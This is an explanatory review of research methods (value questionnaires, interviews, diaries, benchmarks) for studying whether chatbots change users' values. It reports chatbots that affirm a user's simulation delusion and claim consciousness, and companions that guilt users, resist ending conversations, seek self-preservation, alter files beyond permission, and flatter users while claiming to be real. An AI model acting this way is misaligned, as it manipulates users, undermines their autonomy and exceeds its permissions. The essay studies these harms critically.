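# Qualitative and ethnographic methods for studying how deployed AI shapes user values

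## What changes in values are and why model tests miss them

Many people now talk with AI chatbots every day about their work, relationships and beliefs. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and AI safety want to know whether months or years of these conversations change what people care about. Some use qualitative methods, which draw mainly on what people say, write and do, through sources such as interviews, diaries and the text of conversations. Others borrow from ethnography, in which anthropologists spend long periods with a group to learn how its members live and think. Both approaches study deployed systems, meaning products already in public use, and the people who use them. Most AI tests examine only the model, the program that generates a chatbot's text.

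An invented case illustrates what the research has to sort out. Ines, a 34-year-old hospital nurse, starts using a chatbot in January to plan meals and reword awkward emails. By spring she talks with it most evenings about the ward and her family. During the year she turns down a promotion to ward manager and stops going to church and to Sunday lunch with her parents. In December she signs a contract to work abroad. Her sister blames the chatbot, but Ines thinks she has finally worked out what she wants.

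The choices alone are not enough to determine who is right. A researcher would need to know what mattered to Ines in January, preferably from something she recorded then, since her memory of it may also have changed. The researcher would also need to see what Ines asked for and what she ignored in the conversations, and learn what else happened that year, such as whether a relationship ended or a friend emigrated and kept sending photographs. It would also help to know what the company trained its product to do, and how Ines interprets the story after seeing the record.

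### Values, preferences, beliefs and habits

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) defines a value as what a person considers important, a belief as what they take to be true, and a preference as what they choose over something else. Habits, which are things people do without deciding each time, belong alongside these.

Any of these could explain Ines's year. Suppose she refused the promotion because she believed that ward managers work every weekend. If she would take the job on learning that they don't, a belief changed and her values may not have. The Sunday lunches may have stopped because her shifts moved and the habit broke. Choosing the contract over the promotion is a preference that could come from quite different values, such as a taste for novelty, a desire for the higher salary, or a wish to send money home. To claim that her values changed, a researcher would need to find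 a pattern across work, family, money and religion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, makes a similar distinction within its term "situational disempowerment", which covers inaccurate beliefs, value judgments that are not authentically the person's own, and actions out of line with the person's values.

Much of this research draws on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) repeats his definition of values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance from person to person, and guide how a person or group lives. The theory derives values from three universal requirements: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive. Schwartz originally listed ten values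 and arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Self-direction, stimulation and hedonism (openness to change) sit opposite conformity, tradition and security (conservation), and power and achievement sit opposite universalism and benevolence.

The 2012 version divides the same circle into 19 narrower values, which can show differences that a researcher using only the broader values would miss. Security, for instance, splits into personal safety and the stability of society. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for societal security strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal security did not predict it at all.

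The circle also offers a rough check on whether a person's values have changed. If Ines has moved towards self-direction, stimulation, its neighbour, should also rise somewhat, and security or conformity should fall. If one value jumps while the others stay the same, the change looks more like noise or the effect of one particular issue. This check assumes that changes within a person follow the same structure as differences between people, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

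### The questionnaire, and a worked example of centring

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-RR, is the current instrument for measuring the 19 values. It has 57 items, three for each value, and most people finish it in four to eight minutes. Each item describes a person in one sentence. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives "It is important to her to have a good time" as an example for hedonism. Respondents rate how similar that person is to themselves, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The word "value" never appears, which helps with people who have never put their values into words. Four of the six answers express some similarity and two express none, because people tend to think it desirable to call values important and so choose answers near the upper end.

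In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and the values fell around the circle in the predicted order. This is good evidence that the PVQ-RR can tell people and groups apart, but weaker evidence that it can track one person over time. Each value has three items, so a one-point change in one answer moves the score by a third of a point, and Ines might answer differently after a bad shift. Yun and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 20 people after a month of chatbot use, but they were studying whether an AI could infer those people's values.

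People also use rating scales differently. One respondent gives 5s and 6s to everything, another seldom goes above 4, and the same person can drift between the two styles. Researchers therefore often centre the scores by subtracting a person's average rating across all items from their rating for each value. The example below uses only four of Ines's values and shows two possible sets of December ratings, with centred scores in brackets.

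| Value | January | December A | December B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction (action) | 4 (−0.5) | 5 (−0.5) | 6 (+0.5) |
| Benevolence (caring) | 5 (+0.5) | 6 (+0.5) | 6 (+0.5) |
| Security (personal) | 5 (+0.5) | 6 (+0.5) | 5 (−0.5) |
| Tradition | 4 (−0.5) | 5 (−0.5) | 5 (−0.5) |
| Her average | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

In December A, every rating has risen by one point and the centred scores have not changed. Her priorities are the same, and she is probably just giving higher ratings. In December B, her average is again 5.5, but self-direction has overtaken security. Her raw rating for security is 5 in both months, so someone reading only the raw ratings would miss its drop from joint first to joint last.

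Centred scores always sum to zero, so they cannot show a person coming to care more about everything. December A might be that kind of change. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a person's average rating can itself be meaningful, since someone who rates many values highly may simply be more guided by values than someone who rates them all low. Schwartz's manual *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016) specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not, and a study of change would benefit from reporting both. The related Human Values Scale numbers its answers the other way round, with 1 for "very much like me", according to its documentation at GESIS, a German social-science institute, so anyone comparing Ines with respondents to that scale has to reverse one set of scores first.

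### What would count as manipulation

Suppose December B is what happened. The sister calls it manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. A researcher would need to look for different evidence under each of the main definitions.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, treat online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weak points in how a person makes decisions. To apply this to Ines, a researcher must find out what she understood at the time about how the product was influencing her. The researcher can ask her, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) caution in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that users may be wrong about how a system works, which even its designers do not fully understand, and that asking "did it change you?" makes people more likely to say yes. The definition also leaves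 out tactics that everyone involved can see, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as examples. Many people would call a companion chatbot manipulative if it begged its user not to log off, even though it would be hiding very little.

Manipulation can also be defined as influence that bypasses reasoning. Read strictly, this definition covers little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis, but a loose reading includes any appeal to feeling, even graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Under more recent versions, a manipulator makes a person's deliberation worse, for example by planting false beliefs or unwarranted guilt. Applying these versions requires evidence about the decision itself, such as which options Ines considered in the week she refused the promotion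 and whether the chatbot's replies left out the strongest reasons for taking it. Transcripts show what the chatbot told her, but only Ines can say how she used it in making her decision.

Researchers have to look for incentives and intent in the AI system and the company behind it, rather than in the users. Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. A chatbot trained on users' approval could have this incentive even if no engineer intended it. To establish that it does, a researcher needs to know the whole training set-up, including the data, which interviews with users can't supply. A system that has the incentive may still not act on it. For intent, Carroll and colleagues ask whether the system's behaviour makes sense as planning towards some objective. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether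 the system adapts to keep its influence. The philosopher Michael Klenk sets a lower bar for manipulation, which he defines as influence by someone who does not care whether the method shows the target any good reasons. That seems to fit a company that tunes a product for time spent, and the evidence for it would be the company's records of its design decisions.

Judging harm, the last candidate, requires comparing Ines's life with the one she would have had without the chatbot, which nobody can observe. Carroll and colleagues warn against using her January self as the baseline, because people change without being manipulated and many changes are good for them. A fairer baseline is the "natural shift", the change she would have gone through anyway. Values do change with life events, and Borg and Bardi mention research that found such changes among people who migrate, which Ines is about to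 do. Harm is also a poor definition of manipulation, since manipulation can benefit its target. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up careers for her.

No study of Ines could gather all of this. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, quoted in the Encyclopedia, suggests naming the feature of the influence that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. A field researcher can often document that the replies were one-sided, or that they made leaving feel like a loss, without deciding whether they were manipulative. If a short definition is necessary, manipulation can be defined as influence that works by bypassing a person's deliberation. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, by Klenk and Jeff Hancock, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so loss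 of autonomy needs its own empirical test even when manipulation is clear.

Persuasion, by contrast, gives the person reasons to weigh, and the person usually knows that someone is trying to change their mind. If the chatbot laid out the case for and against working abroad and Ines found the case for it better, she was persuaded. She may also have grown, with the chatbot as little more than a sounding board. The sign of such growth is endorsement, meaning that on informed reflection she approves of both the change and how it came about. She could approve of one and not the other, just as the student in the Encyclopedia's example might be glad of her career and still resent the teacher's methods. Endorsement is also less reliable than it looks, because in December Ines judges the change by the priorities she holds then. If the conversations shaped those priorities, they may have shaped her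 approval too. Showing her the January answers and the old transcripts helps, but it does not remove this difficulty.

### Three questions

All of this comes down to three questions that a researcher can put to any case, and that every method in this field answers unevenly:

1. Did the person change?
2. Did the AI contribute?
3. Would the person endorse the change?

The answers are independent of one another. Ines may have changed for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The chatbot may have contributed a great deal to a change she is happy with. She may also regret a change that came from an entirely fair conversation, and her regret alone would not make the conversation manipulative. To tell whether she changed, researchers need measurements from at least two points in time. Judging the AI's contribution requires a comparison with other users or with what was already under way in her life.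 Researchers have to talk to her to find out whether she endorses the change.

### What a benchmark can observe

A benchmark is a standard test for models. Testers send a fixed set of prompts, or have a simulated user hold a conversation, and then score the replies. The simulated user is generally another language model, and a further model often does the scoring. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) lists the weaknesses of earlier mental health benchmarks. Their conversations typically lasted 8 to 20 turns, whereas documented cases of harm often involve hundreds or thousands of exchanges. Model judges also overrated replies and missed failures that human experts caught.

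Their own study, from April 2026, is a much better test. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.0 Instant that ran to 116 turns, about 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). During the conversation, Lee comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and the chatbot takes on a name and claims to be conscious. The team then tested five models with none of this history, the first 50 turns, or all 116, presenting the chatbot's side as if the model being tested had written it. Each model then answered test prompts from Lee, such as questions about stopping his psychiatric medication or cutting off his family. The team used twelve prompts in every condition and four more only with the full history, which produced 200 replies. Human coders scored 195 of them from 0 to 3 on risky behaviour, such as accepting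 the delusion as true, and on protective behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

| Model | Mean risk | Mean safety | As the history grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | no significant change; risk already 1.65 with no history |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at 50 turns, then 2.47 |
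| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 at 50 turns |

The same conversation history made some models worse and others better. GPT-4o's risk score was 0.44 higher than GPT-5.2's with no history and 1.46 higher after 50 turns. Testing only opening messages would have identified the safer model but badly understated the difference.

The exact figures are not fully reliable. Most cells of the design hold a single reply, although fresh replies in two cells mostly took the same stance. One person coded 135 of the replies alone. The coders did not know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much history came before it, which could have biased a main finding, the effect of history. Still, coders agreed well (.86 on replies that three people scored), and the split between the two groups of models is too wide for these flaws to explain.

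The study cannot show Lee changing, because the conversation ends with the model's reply. When Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 declined and instead drafted an appeal for their support. It is a good letter, but Nicholls and colleagues say that nobody knows whether someone deep in a delusion would accept it. They also wonder whether the model's formal manner might make its help easier to refuse. The scores also concern beliefs, so they don't show whether months of such conversations would change what a person cares about.

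The test setting also lacks other features of real use. A history of 116 turns is long for a test but much shorter than a year of evening conversations. GPT-5.0 Instant wrote the chatbot's half of that history, so the tested models had no chance to steer Lee elsewhere earlier. The team used the developers' interface with no system prompt (a company's standing instructions to its model), and Nicholls and colleagues note that this can differ from the product people use. Incentives are also hard to detect from single replies. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender system cannot get anyone addicted in a single step, though it might over many. The family and the psychiatrist appear only as topics, so they cannot answer back the way Ines's sister does.

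Still, benchmarks do some things that field studies cannot. Because the five models were given the same material, the differences between their replies come from the models and not from the sort of people who chose them. Other researchers can repeat the test, since the transcript, prompts and replies are public. A company can run it before release, in time to prevent harm, and no vulnerable person has to read the worst replies. Fieldworkers can also use the results to decide what to look for in a transcript. For example, Gemini's replies sometimes urged Lee to stay on his medication while treating the simulation as real, and a quick reader could easily mistake such replies for safe ones.

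Fieldworkers lack that control. They cannot repeat Ines's year with a different model, and they meet her only after she has chosen to use a chatbot and agreed to talk about it. But they can ask her what she considered when she turned down the promotion.

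## Interviews with users

A researcher who wanted to learn what Ines considered in the week she turned down the promotion would most likely use a semi-structured interview, in which the interviewer prepares the topics but can follow up on whatever the participant brings up. This format suits subjects researchers don't yet understand well enough to write a questionnaire about. It also gives the interviewer a lot of influence over the answers, so small decisions about whom to ask and how to ask them matter a great deal.

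### Finding people and asking about change

In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied people in romantic relationships with AI companions, which are chatbots used as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not a company sells them for that purpose. The team contacted more than 200 bloggers on rednote, a Chinese social media platform, recruited 30 participants and recorded over 62 hours of interviews. Participants had to be in an ongoing relationship with an AI and have at least ten posts or comments about it on the platform. These requirements excluded people who might invent a relationship for the fee, but also anyone who had ended a relationship or preferred to keep it private.

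The 30 people had a lot in common. Twenty-five used the pronoun "she", 21 mentioned the same popular blogger, and at least two were friends. When several of them describe a change in similar words, they may have picked up those words from the community. Fourteen had been with their AI partner for five months or less, a short time for seeing a change in values. Payment also rose with the length and depth of the session, which may have encouraged fuller and more dramatic stories.

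The topic guide began with how participants first came to use an AI partner and ended with the risks they saw in it. An early question was about their life and emotional state when they started, and their answers are the closest a researcher can get to a baseline in a single interview.

It helps to ask users about specific events before asking for their opinions. A user who begins by saying that the chatbot made her more independent has committed to that account and will probably choose examples that fit it. If she starts by describing the evening she wrote to decline a promotion, she has to say whom she called first and what she typed, and a researcher can check some of those details.

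Pang and colleagues also based interview questions on material from the participants. Two to five days before each interview, they asked for a screenshot, a post or a short anecdote about a memorable moment with the AI. Everyone sent at least one. Two researchers read the submissions and wrote questions about them, such as what had been going on when the participant took the screenshot. This ties the interview to a record from the time. But people send the moments that moved them, and a change in values may owe more to many routine conversations. A researcher could ask for a second screenshot from a randomly chosen date.

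Questions about influence are the hardest to word. Participants who also had a human partner heard one that asked whether their patience with friction and misunderstanding in human relationships had changed since they began using an AI partner. The question names a particular change and dates it from the arrival of the AI, so a cooperative participant can simply agree. A less leading version would be:

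> Tell me about the last time you and your partner disagreed. What did each of you do afterwards? How would that have gone two years ago?

The interviewer asks for the participant's explanation only if the participant describes a difference. They might name the AI, a new baby, or nothing in particular. This approach takes longer and sometimes produces nothing, so it makes sense to keep the direct question too and ask it last.

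Participants' answers also depend on who interviews them. The main interviewers in this study told participants that they used conversational AI themselves and that two of them had experimented with AI intimacy. Several participants were relieved not to have to defend their attachment, and they described sexual and romantic experiences that they might have kept from a sceptic. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their familiarity with the culture could also bias their analysis towards favourable readings.

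### From transcripts to themes

Researchers usually analyse interviews with thematic analysis, labelling passages of text and grouping the labels into recurring patterns. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026), first circulated as "She's Like a Person but Better", describes the process in detail. The study combines a survey of 202 people with interviews of 15 heavy users of ChatGPT and 15 of Replika, an app sold for companionship. The lead researchers read the transcripts several times and made notes. They then labelled every passage that seemed meaningful and grouped the labels, called codes, into candidate themes. They checked each theme against the coded passages and then against all the transcripts, merging, splitting or dropping some themes as they did so. Finally, they defined and named the themes and chose quotations.

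Suppose Ines says of the Sunday lunches, "I used to feel guilty when I skipped. Now I think, it's my day off." An analyst might code this as "less guilt about family" and "my time is mine". Elsewhere she says she doesn't owe the ward anything, which becomes a third code, and the analyst groups all three under a candidate theme, "fewer obligations". The analyst then looks for passages that don't fit, such as a story about covering a colleague's shift without being asked. If there are several, the analyst narrows the theme to something like "fewer obligations to family", which is much weaker evidence of a changed value.

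Pang and colleagues used a more formal process. Three researchers separately coded the 15 longest transcripts and met over seven weeks to settle their disagreements, then two team members applied the agreed codes to the rest. Because the team started with the longest transcripts, the most talkative participants had the most influence on the codes. The final codebook has 57 codes, each with a rule for when to use it. "Self-discovery" (ten cases) applies when a participant attributes new self-knowledge to the relationship, and "social desire reduction" (eight cases) applies when a participant attributes seeing less of other people to the AI's availability. Both figures are counts of what participants believe about causes, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

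Researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, the point at which new interviews add no new codes. Manoli and colleagues instead settled on 15 people per group as a balance between depth and variety, and note that 10 to 20 is typical in their field. They used Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke's reflexive thematic analysis, in which themes are the researcher's interpretation and another reader could always find more. Pang and colleagues ended up with the 30 people whose relationships they could verify. A study of changing values has a further reason to continue if some kind of case is still missing. The most useful missing case is often someone who has talked with a chatbot every night for two years and thinks it made no difference.

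### What people say has changed

Two smaller studies cover more unusual users. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who say that long, intense chatbot use detached them from reality. The team's poster on the same interviews, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), reports fifteen interviewees as of 8 April 2026. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed ten women who had built or modified "agentic" companions, which have long-term memory, tools such as email, and timers that activate them while the user is away.

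| Study | Participants | Source of participants | Length | Probably missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 30 people in intimate relationships with AI | rednote | 40–180 minutes | people who left, or never posted about it |
| Manoli and colleagues | 15 ChatGPT and 15 Replika users | volunteers from the survey | 45–90 minutes | people who use the chatbot for three hours a week or less |
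| Yang and colleagues | 9 people who report a delusional spiral | an online community for people with that experience | 60–90 minutes | people still in a spiral |
| Feng and colleagues | 10 women who built or modified a companion | public posts on social media | about an hour | people who use a companion as it comes |

The clearest reports of change concern the standards people apply to one another. One woman told Pang and colleagues that her AI partner was her soulmate and her husband "the daily necessity". Their codebook lists six cases of people judging human partners inferior to the AI, and five of people losing patience with human imperfection. A 43-year-old Replika user in Manoli and colleagues' study stopped looking for human dates as soon as he met his companion, which gave him all he needed "without the hassle". He also believed romance was no longer realistic after his divorce and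 while raising a child. The interview cannot show how much each factor contributed to his decision.

Other participants moved the other way. One of Pang's interviewees got on better with her real partner once the AI had taken on some of the emotional strain. Another vented to an AI modelled on a man she had a crush on, and gradually accepted that nothing would come of it. Nearly all the Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allow. Many of these people probably changed only whom they prefer to turn to in a given moment. A man who sends photographs of his lunch to the AI before he sends them to his friends may still want the same thing he did before, a reply from someone.

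Pang and colleagues explain the mixed results with what they call the AI Amplifier Effect, in which the AI intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings, so people who set out to heal tend to heal and people who are avoiding others withdraw further. The idea is reasonable and fits the accounts, but the evidence for how people started out comes from the same interviews as the evidence for how they ended up. Someone who feels better now may well remember having set out to heal, even if they didn't. One participant described language models as a mirror that reflects a person's attachments and traumas in amplified form, so the theory is partly the participants' own. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure people's emotional state before the relationship begins.

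Feng and colleagues report that some users came to prioritize their companion's wishes, a change for which the other studies give only indirect evidence. One participant first used Claude to satisfy her own desires. Once she came to see it as her partner, she built it a "desire system", a file in which it could record wishes that might never come true. Another did exhausting work to connect an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. The companion used the tool only a few times, but she did not regret the work. A third deleted much of her system prompt because the companion found it too controlling. In the study by Pang and colleagues, six people deleted all of their companions' instructions for similar reasons. One of Manoli's Replika users backs up her companion's chats at least once a month out of a sense of duty.

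A false belief that the AI has feelings does not explain all of these cases. One of Feng's participants said she knew AI had no consciousness, but that hers still felt like a being with a soul. Another had set the timer that woke her companion, which then looked up a school she had once mentioned regretting not attending. She said that waking him was programmed, but that what he did next was "something he decided at that moment". The women understood the mechanism and still cared about the agent's wishes. In Schwartz's terms, this looks more like benevolence toward a new recipient than a new value.

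This care had limits. One woman required confirmation before her companion spent money, and another restricted hers to read-only access after it altered files on her computer. Feng and colleagues did not independently verify how any of these systems worked, although some participants demonstrated theirs during the interview. They also point out that a companion's expressed wishes can affect what its user allows it to do. That would be more worrying if companies designed companions to ask more persuasively.

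Changes in how people see themselves were often welcome. A participant in the study by Pang and colleagues said that her AI partner had taught her to love herself. A 50-year-old Replika user told Manoli and colleagues that her Replika had made her less anxious around other people. All of Manoli's Replika interviewees reported benefits to their mental health, yet Replika users in the survey had higher depression scores than ChatGPT users (4.30 versus 3.09). These findings are compatible if depressed people are more likely to choose Replika, but we cannot tell from a survey taken once whether that explains the difference or whether Replika makes people more depressed.

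The people in Yang's study had more drastic experiences. They often started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intense work on grand theories, with the chatbot as an "intellectual authority". Some came to believe that it was alive, and some saw themselves as having a mission. They contacted strangers about their discoveries or pursued patents, and some lost sleep, money or friends. Most of this concerns beliefs about the AI and their own importance. One participant, though, said that the chatbot plays on what a person most strives for, in this case "discovery and visibility and validation". If that is right, people already had these values, and the chatbot offered a false way of satisfying them.

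### Influence that people do not notice

The main objection to interviews has two parts, which need different answers. The first is that people cannot report an influence they did not notice, and the second is that they revise their memories to fit their present views.

Participants notice a good deal about how their AI companions behave. A man in the study by Pang and colleagues said that his companion went quiet whenever he talked about going out with female friends, which made him feel guilty. A woman apologised to hers so often that she felt she was losing her sense of agency. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), another interview study, participants said that companions may resist a change of topic or seem reluctant to end a conversation. Some interpreted behaviour such as requests for documents recording the relationship as an instinct for self-preservation. Participants can notice a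 tactic without knowing whether it comes from the company's training, their own prompt or the pattern of earlier chats.

Omissions are much harder to spot. If the chatbot never mentioned the best reason for taking the promotion, Ines would have nothing to remember. A few people do notice omissions in hindsight. One participant told Pang and colleagues that the AI had magnified her personality flaws by never challenging them, but she could say so only because she had some idea of what a challenge would have looked like. The direct test would be to have a chatbot push people in a known direction and then ask whether they noticed, but this requires control of the chatbot, which none of these interviewers had.

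The second half of the objection applies most strongly to Yang's participants. They had come out of the experience and joined a community organised around it, so they had a shared story available before any researcher interviewed them. One of them said, "I was just wrong." This may be accurate, but it is a later judgement of an earlier self. Happier stories have the same problem. One woman told Pang and colleagues that her AI partner had guided her from contemplating suicide after a break-up to feeling "extremely confident and sunny". People also recover from break-ups without an AI, and her account alone cannot show how fast she would have recovered without one.

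Dated records help here. Every participant in that study had posted publicly about the relationship at the time, and the researchers used these posts to confirm that the relationship existed. They could also have compared each person's early posts with the interview and asked about any differences. Pairing interviews with diaries allows the same comparison.

Even so, a perfect record of the conversations would not replace the interview. One participant in the same study, who had built an AI version of her dead grandmother, could not recall the exact words of the reply that made her cry. But she remembered crossing the street at the time and feeling that her grandmother was really speaking to her. The chat log contains the reply but not where she was when she received it. Similarly, a log of the companion's search for the school would show a visit to a website. Only the companion's owner could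 say that she had put that regret aside long ago, and that being reminded of it made her feel someone had been paying attention.

Researchers can also learn from interviews what happened outside the chat and in what order. A 37-year-old man told Manoli and colleagues that he began asking ChatGPT for medical advice after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and later started confiding in it. In the log alone, a researcher would see medical questions followed by personal ones, which could suggest that the product drew him in. Knowing about the son's illness makes it at least as plausible that he was a frightened parent who needed somebody to talk to. A researcher with access to the log could also check the order of events he described.

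Third, interviews can show whether people endorse the changes they report, and their answers are often divided. A woman in the study by Pang and colleagues said she had become more selfish since she started talking with her AI partner, and that her friends, partner and therapist had noticed a change for the worse. Her therapist had first suggested chatting with an AI and later advised her not to rely on it too much, but she could not accept that advice because she felt the AI had to be on her side. She seems to disapprove of the change, yet she holds on to the AI she thinks caused it. One of Manoli's ChatGPT users felt that relying on it had made her lazy and unable to think for herself, and she began to monitor how her young son used it. One of Yang's participants had no intention of giving up chatbots: "I'm too productive with them."

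Users' judgments of a chatbot's influence on them fall short of informed endorsement, because most users never learn how the influence worked. Interviewers can better address this in studies where the researchers wrote the chatbot's hidden instructions, because they can reveal the strategy and ask users to judge the influence again.

### When an AI asks the questions

Interviewing is slow. Pang and colleagues spent over 62 hours interviewing 30 people before any analysis began. An AI interviewer could talk with thousands. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), from IDEA at The Ohio State University, describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 2,243 US adults to five groups and asked for their views on immigration and trade tariffs. Some groups talked with a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions. Others took an ordinary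 survey with either closed questions or a single open question.

Participants interviewed by the chatbot gave on average 0.75 more reasons for their views on immigration and 0.63 more for their views on tariffs than the control group, and wrote about 70 and 57 more words respectively. The interview took a median of about 14 minutes, compared with 6 for the control group, but satisfaction was only 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale. When asked for their opinions again afterwards, however, participants had become slightly more polarised, by 0.064 on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs.

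People are unlikely to notice a shift that small in themselves. The researchers found it by asking the same question twice and comparing large groups, so the result supports the first half of the objection to self-report. It also suggests that interviews can change what they measure, a problem known as reactivity. The institute attributes the shift to people's views hardening as they explained their reasons. If so, a human interviewer might have the same effect, but the experiment compared the chatbot only with surveys. Political opinions also differ from feelings about a partner, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

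In a study of Ines, a long interview in January about why her family matters to her could affect what she says in December. A researcher can check for this by giving some participants the short questionnaire but not the January interview, then comparing them with the rest at the end of the year.

An AI interviewer asking about the influence of AI might also confirm whatever story the participant arrives with, because chatbots tend to agree with users and flatter them (sycophancy). In a similar case, one of Yang's participants asked the chatbot to help analyse the spiral.

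## Diary studies

In a diary study, participants record their own experiences at set times or around particular events. They usually rely less on old memories than they would in a later interview, where someone might have to recall how she turned down a promotion several months earlier. An entry may be a few ratings, a paragraph or an annotated screenshot of a conversation. Researchers usually interview the participants as well, to ask what their entries meant.

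### When participants write

| Design | What starts an entry | Suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed times | the calendar, such as every evening or every month | slow change, because the same questions come back at equal intervals | brief moments get lost between entries |
| Random signal | a phone alert at an unpredictable time | moods and other states that are present all day | constant interruption |
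| Defined event | something the participant does or notices, such as a personal chat with an AI | moments of pressure | participants must recognise the event and remember to write |
| Retrospective | a request to look back through saved chats | turning points in a long relationship | hindsight, and a free choice of what to show |

For *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026), 20 people spent a week on Social.AI, a social network where the other accounts are AI agents. Each morning the researchers emailed them a link to a log with questions about how long they had used the network, why, how they felt and how it had affected their daily life. Daily entries suit a new experience like this one, but values change more slowly. A person's concern for security, for example, is unlikely to fall overnight. To track values, a researcher would do better to ask the same few questions every month for a year.

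Health researchers often signal participants at random times to make an entry. *Ecological Momentary Assessment Studies of Binge Eating in Non-Clinical Populations* reviews 23 studies. Those that used random signals sent between three and ten a day. Among the reviewed studies with response rates of 80% or more, all but one asked for at most four responses a day. A random signal could reach Ines at Sunday lunch, when she isn't using the chatbot, but four entries a day would mostly record her mood.

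Event-based diaries are better for capturing pressure, if people fill them in. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) asked people who used chatbots for emotional support to complete a 12-question form after every such conversation for two weeks. The 24 who finished wrote 92 entries, an average of just under four each, when three were required to qualify for the final interview. One of them described using AI "six out of seven days a week", so the entries may cover only a fraction of the conversations. *The Experience Sampling Method in Monitoring Social Interactions Among Children and Adolescents* notes that a missing entry can mean either that nothing happened or that the participant chose not to report it. Combining random prompts with entries that participants start themselves helps with this problem, and 40 of the 61 studies reviewed in *Within‐person associations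 between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers* used both.

Keeping a diary takes effort, and people drop out. Volpato and colleagues lost eight of their 32 participants in two weeks. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), 18 people who used chatbots for emotional support gave interviews but only eight kept the four-week diary, although the diary paid $200 and an interview paid $50. Longer studies lose more people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and got responses from 439 of them (37.1%) about a year later, without asking for a diary in between. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots. If the people whose lives change most are also the most likely to drop out, a year-long diary study could miss the changes it was meant to record.

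One compromise is a "burst" design, in which participants keep a diary for short periods separated by long gaps. Four entries a day for one week in each quarter comes to 112 entries, as many as four a day for 28 days, but spread over a year. None of the 61 smoking studies used bursts, perhaps because people who lapse after quitting tend to do so within weeks. Researchers have more reason to use bursts to study value change, which may be slower.

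### A diary built from old chats

Relationships with AI companions can last much longer than a typical diary study. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) therefore had participants assemble a diary retrospectively from saved conversations. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Ten of the relationships were ongoing and six had ended. The platforms included Replika and Character.AI as well as general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers usually collect the diary before the interview, but Chen and Hiniker interviewed participants first so that they could talk with the lead researcher before deciding whether to share intimate material, and 13 chose to share it.

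Each of these participants received an online whiteboard with 13 prompts about particular moments, such as the start of the relationship, a bedtime conversation or a time they worked on a task together. They had a week to search their chat history, paste in screenshots and, if they wished, fill in the blanks in a sentence. They could skip any prompt and black out anything private. Twelve people used the board, and the thirteenth handed over a complete chat log instead.

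The fill-in-the-blank sentences are the weakest part of the design. For milestone conversations, participants completed a sentence about what they had felt when they realised that "the relationship had changed", and what they then saw the companion as, "rather than just" something else. Chen and Hiniker let people reword these sentences or leave them blank, but anyone who completes this one as written reports a change, and can pick whichever old conversation fits it best.

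Chen and Hiniker identified three groups of chatbot behaviour from the interviews and excerpts. In one, which they call manufacturing intimacy, the chatbots escalated the relationship, took the user's side and claimed to be real. One woman's companion wrote an essay on a topic they had been discussing and thanked "my human partner" in it, which led to the romance. Another woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that backing away was "a very smart thing to do", and she began to trust it more and ask for its judgement more often.

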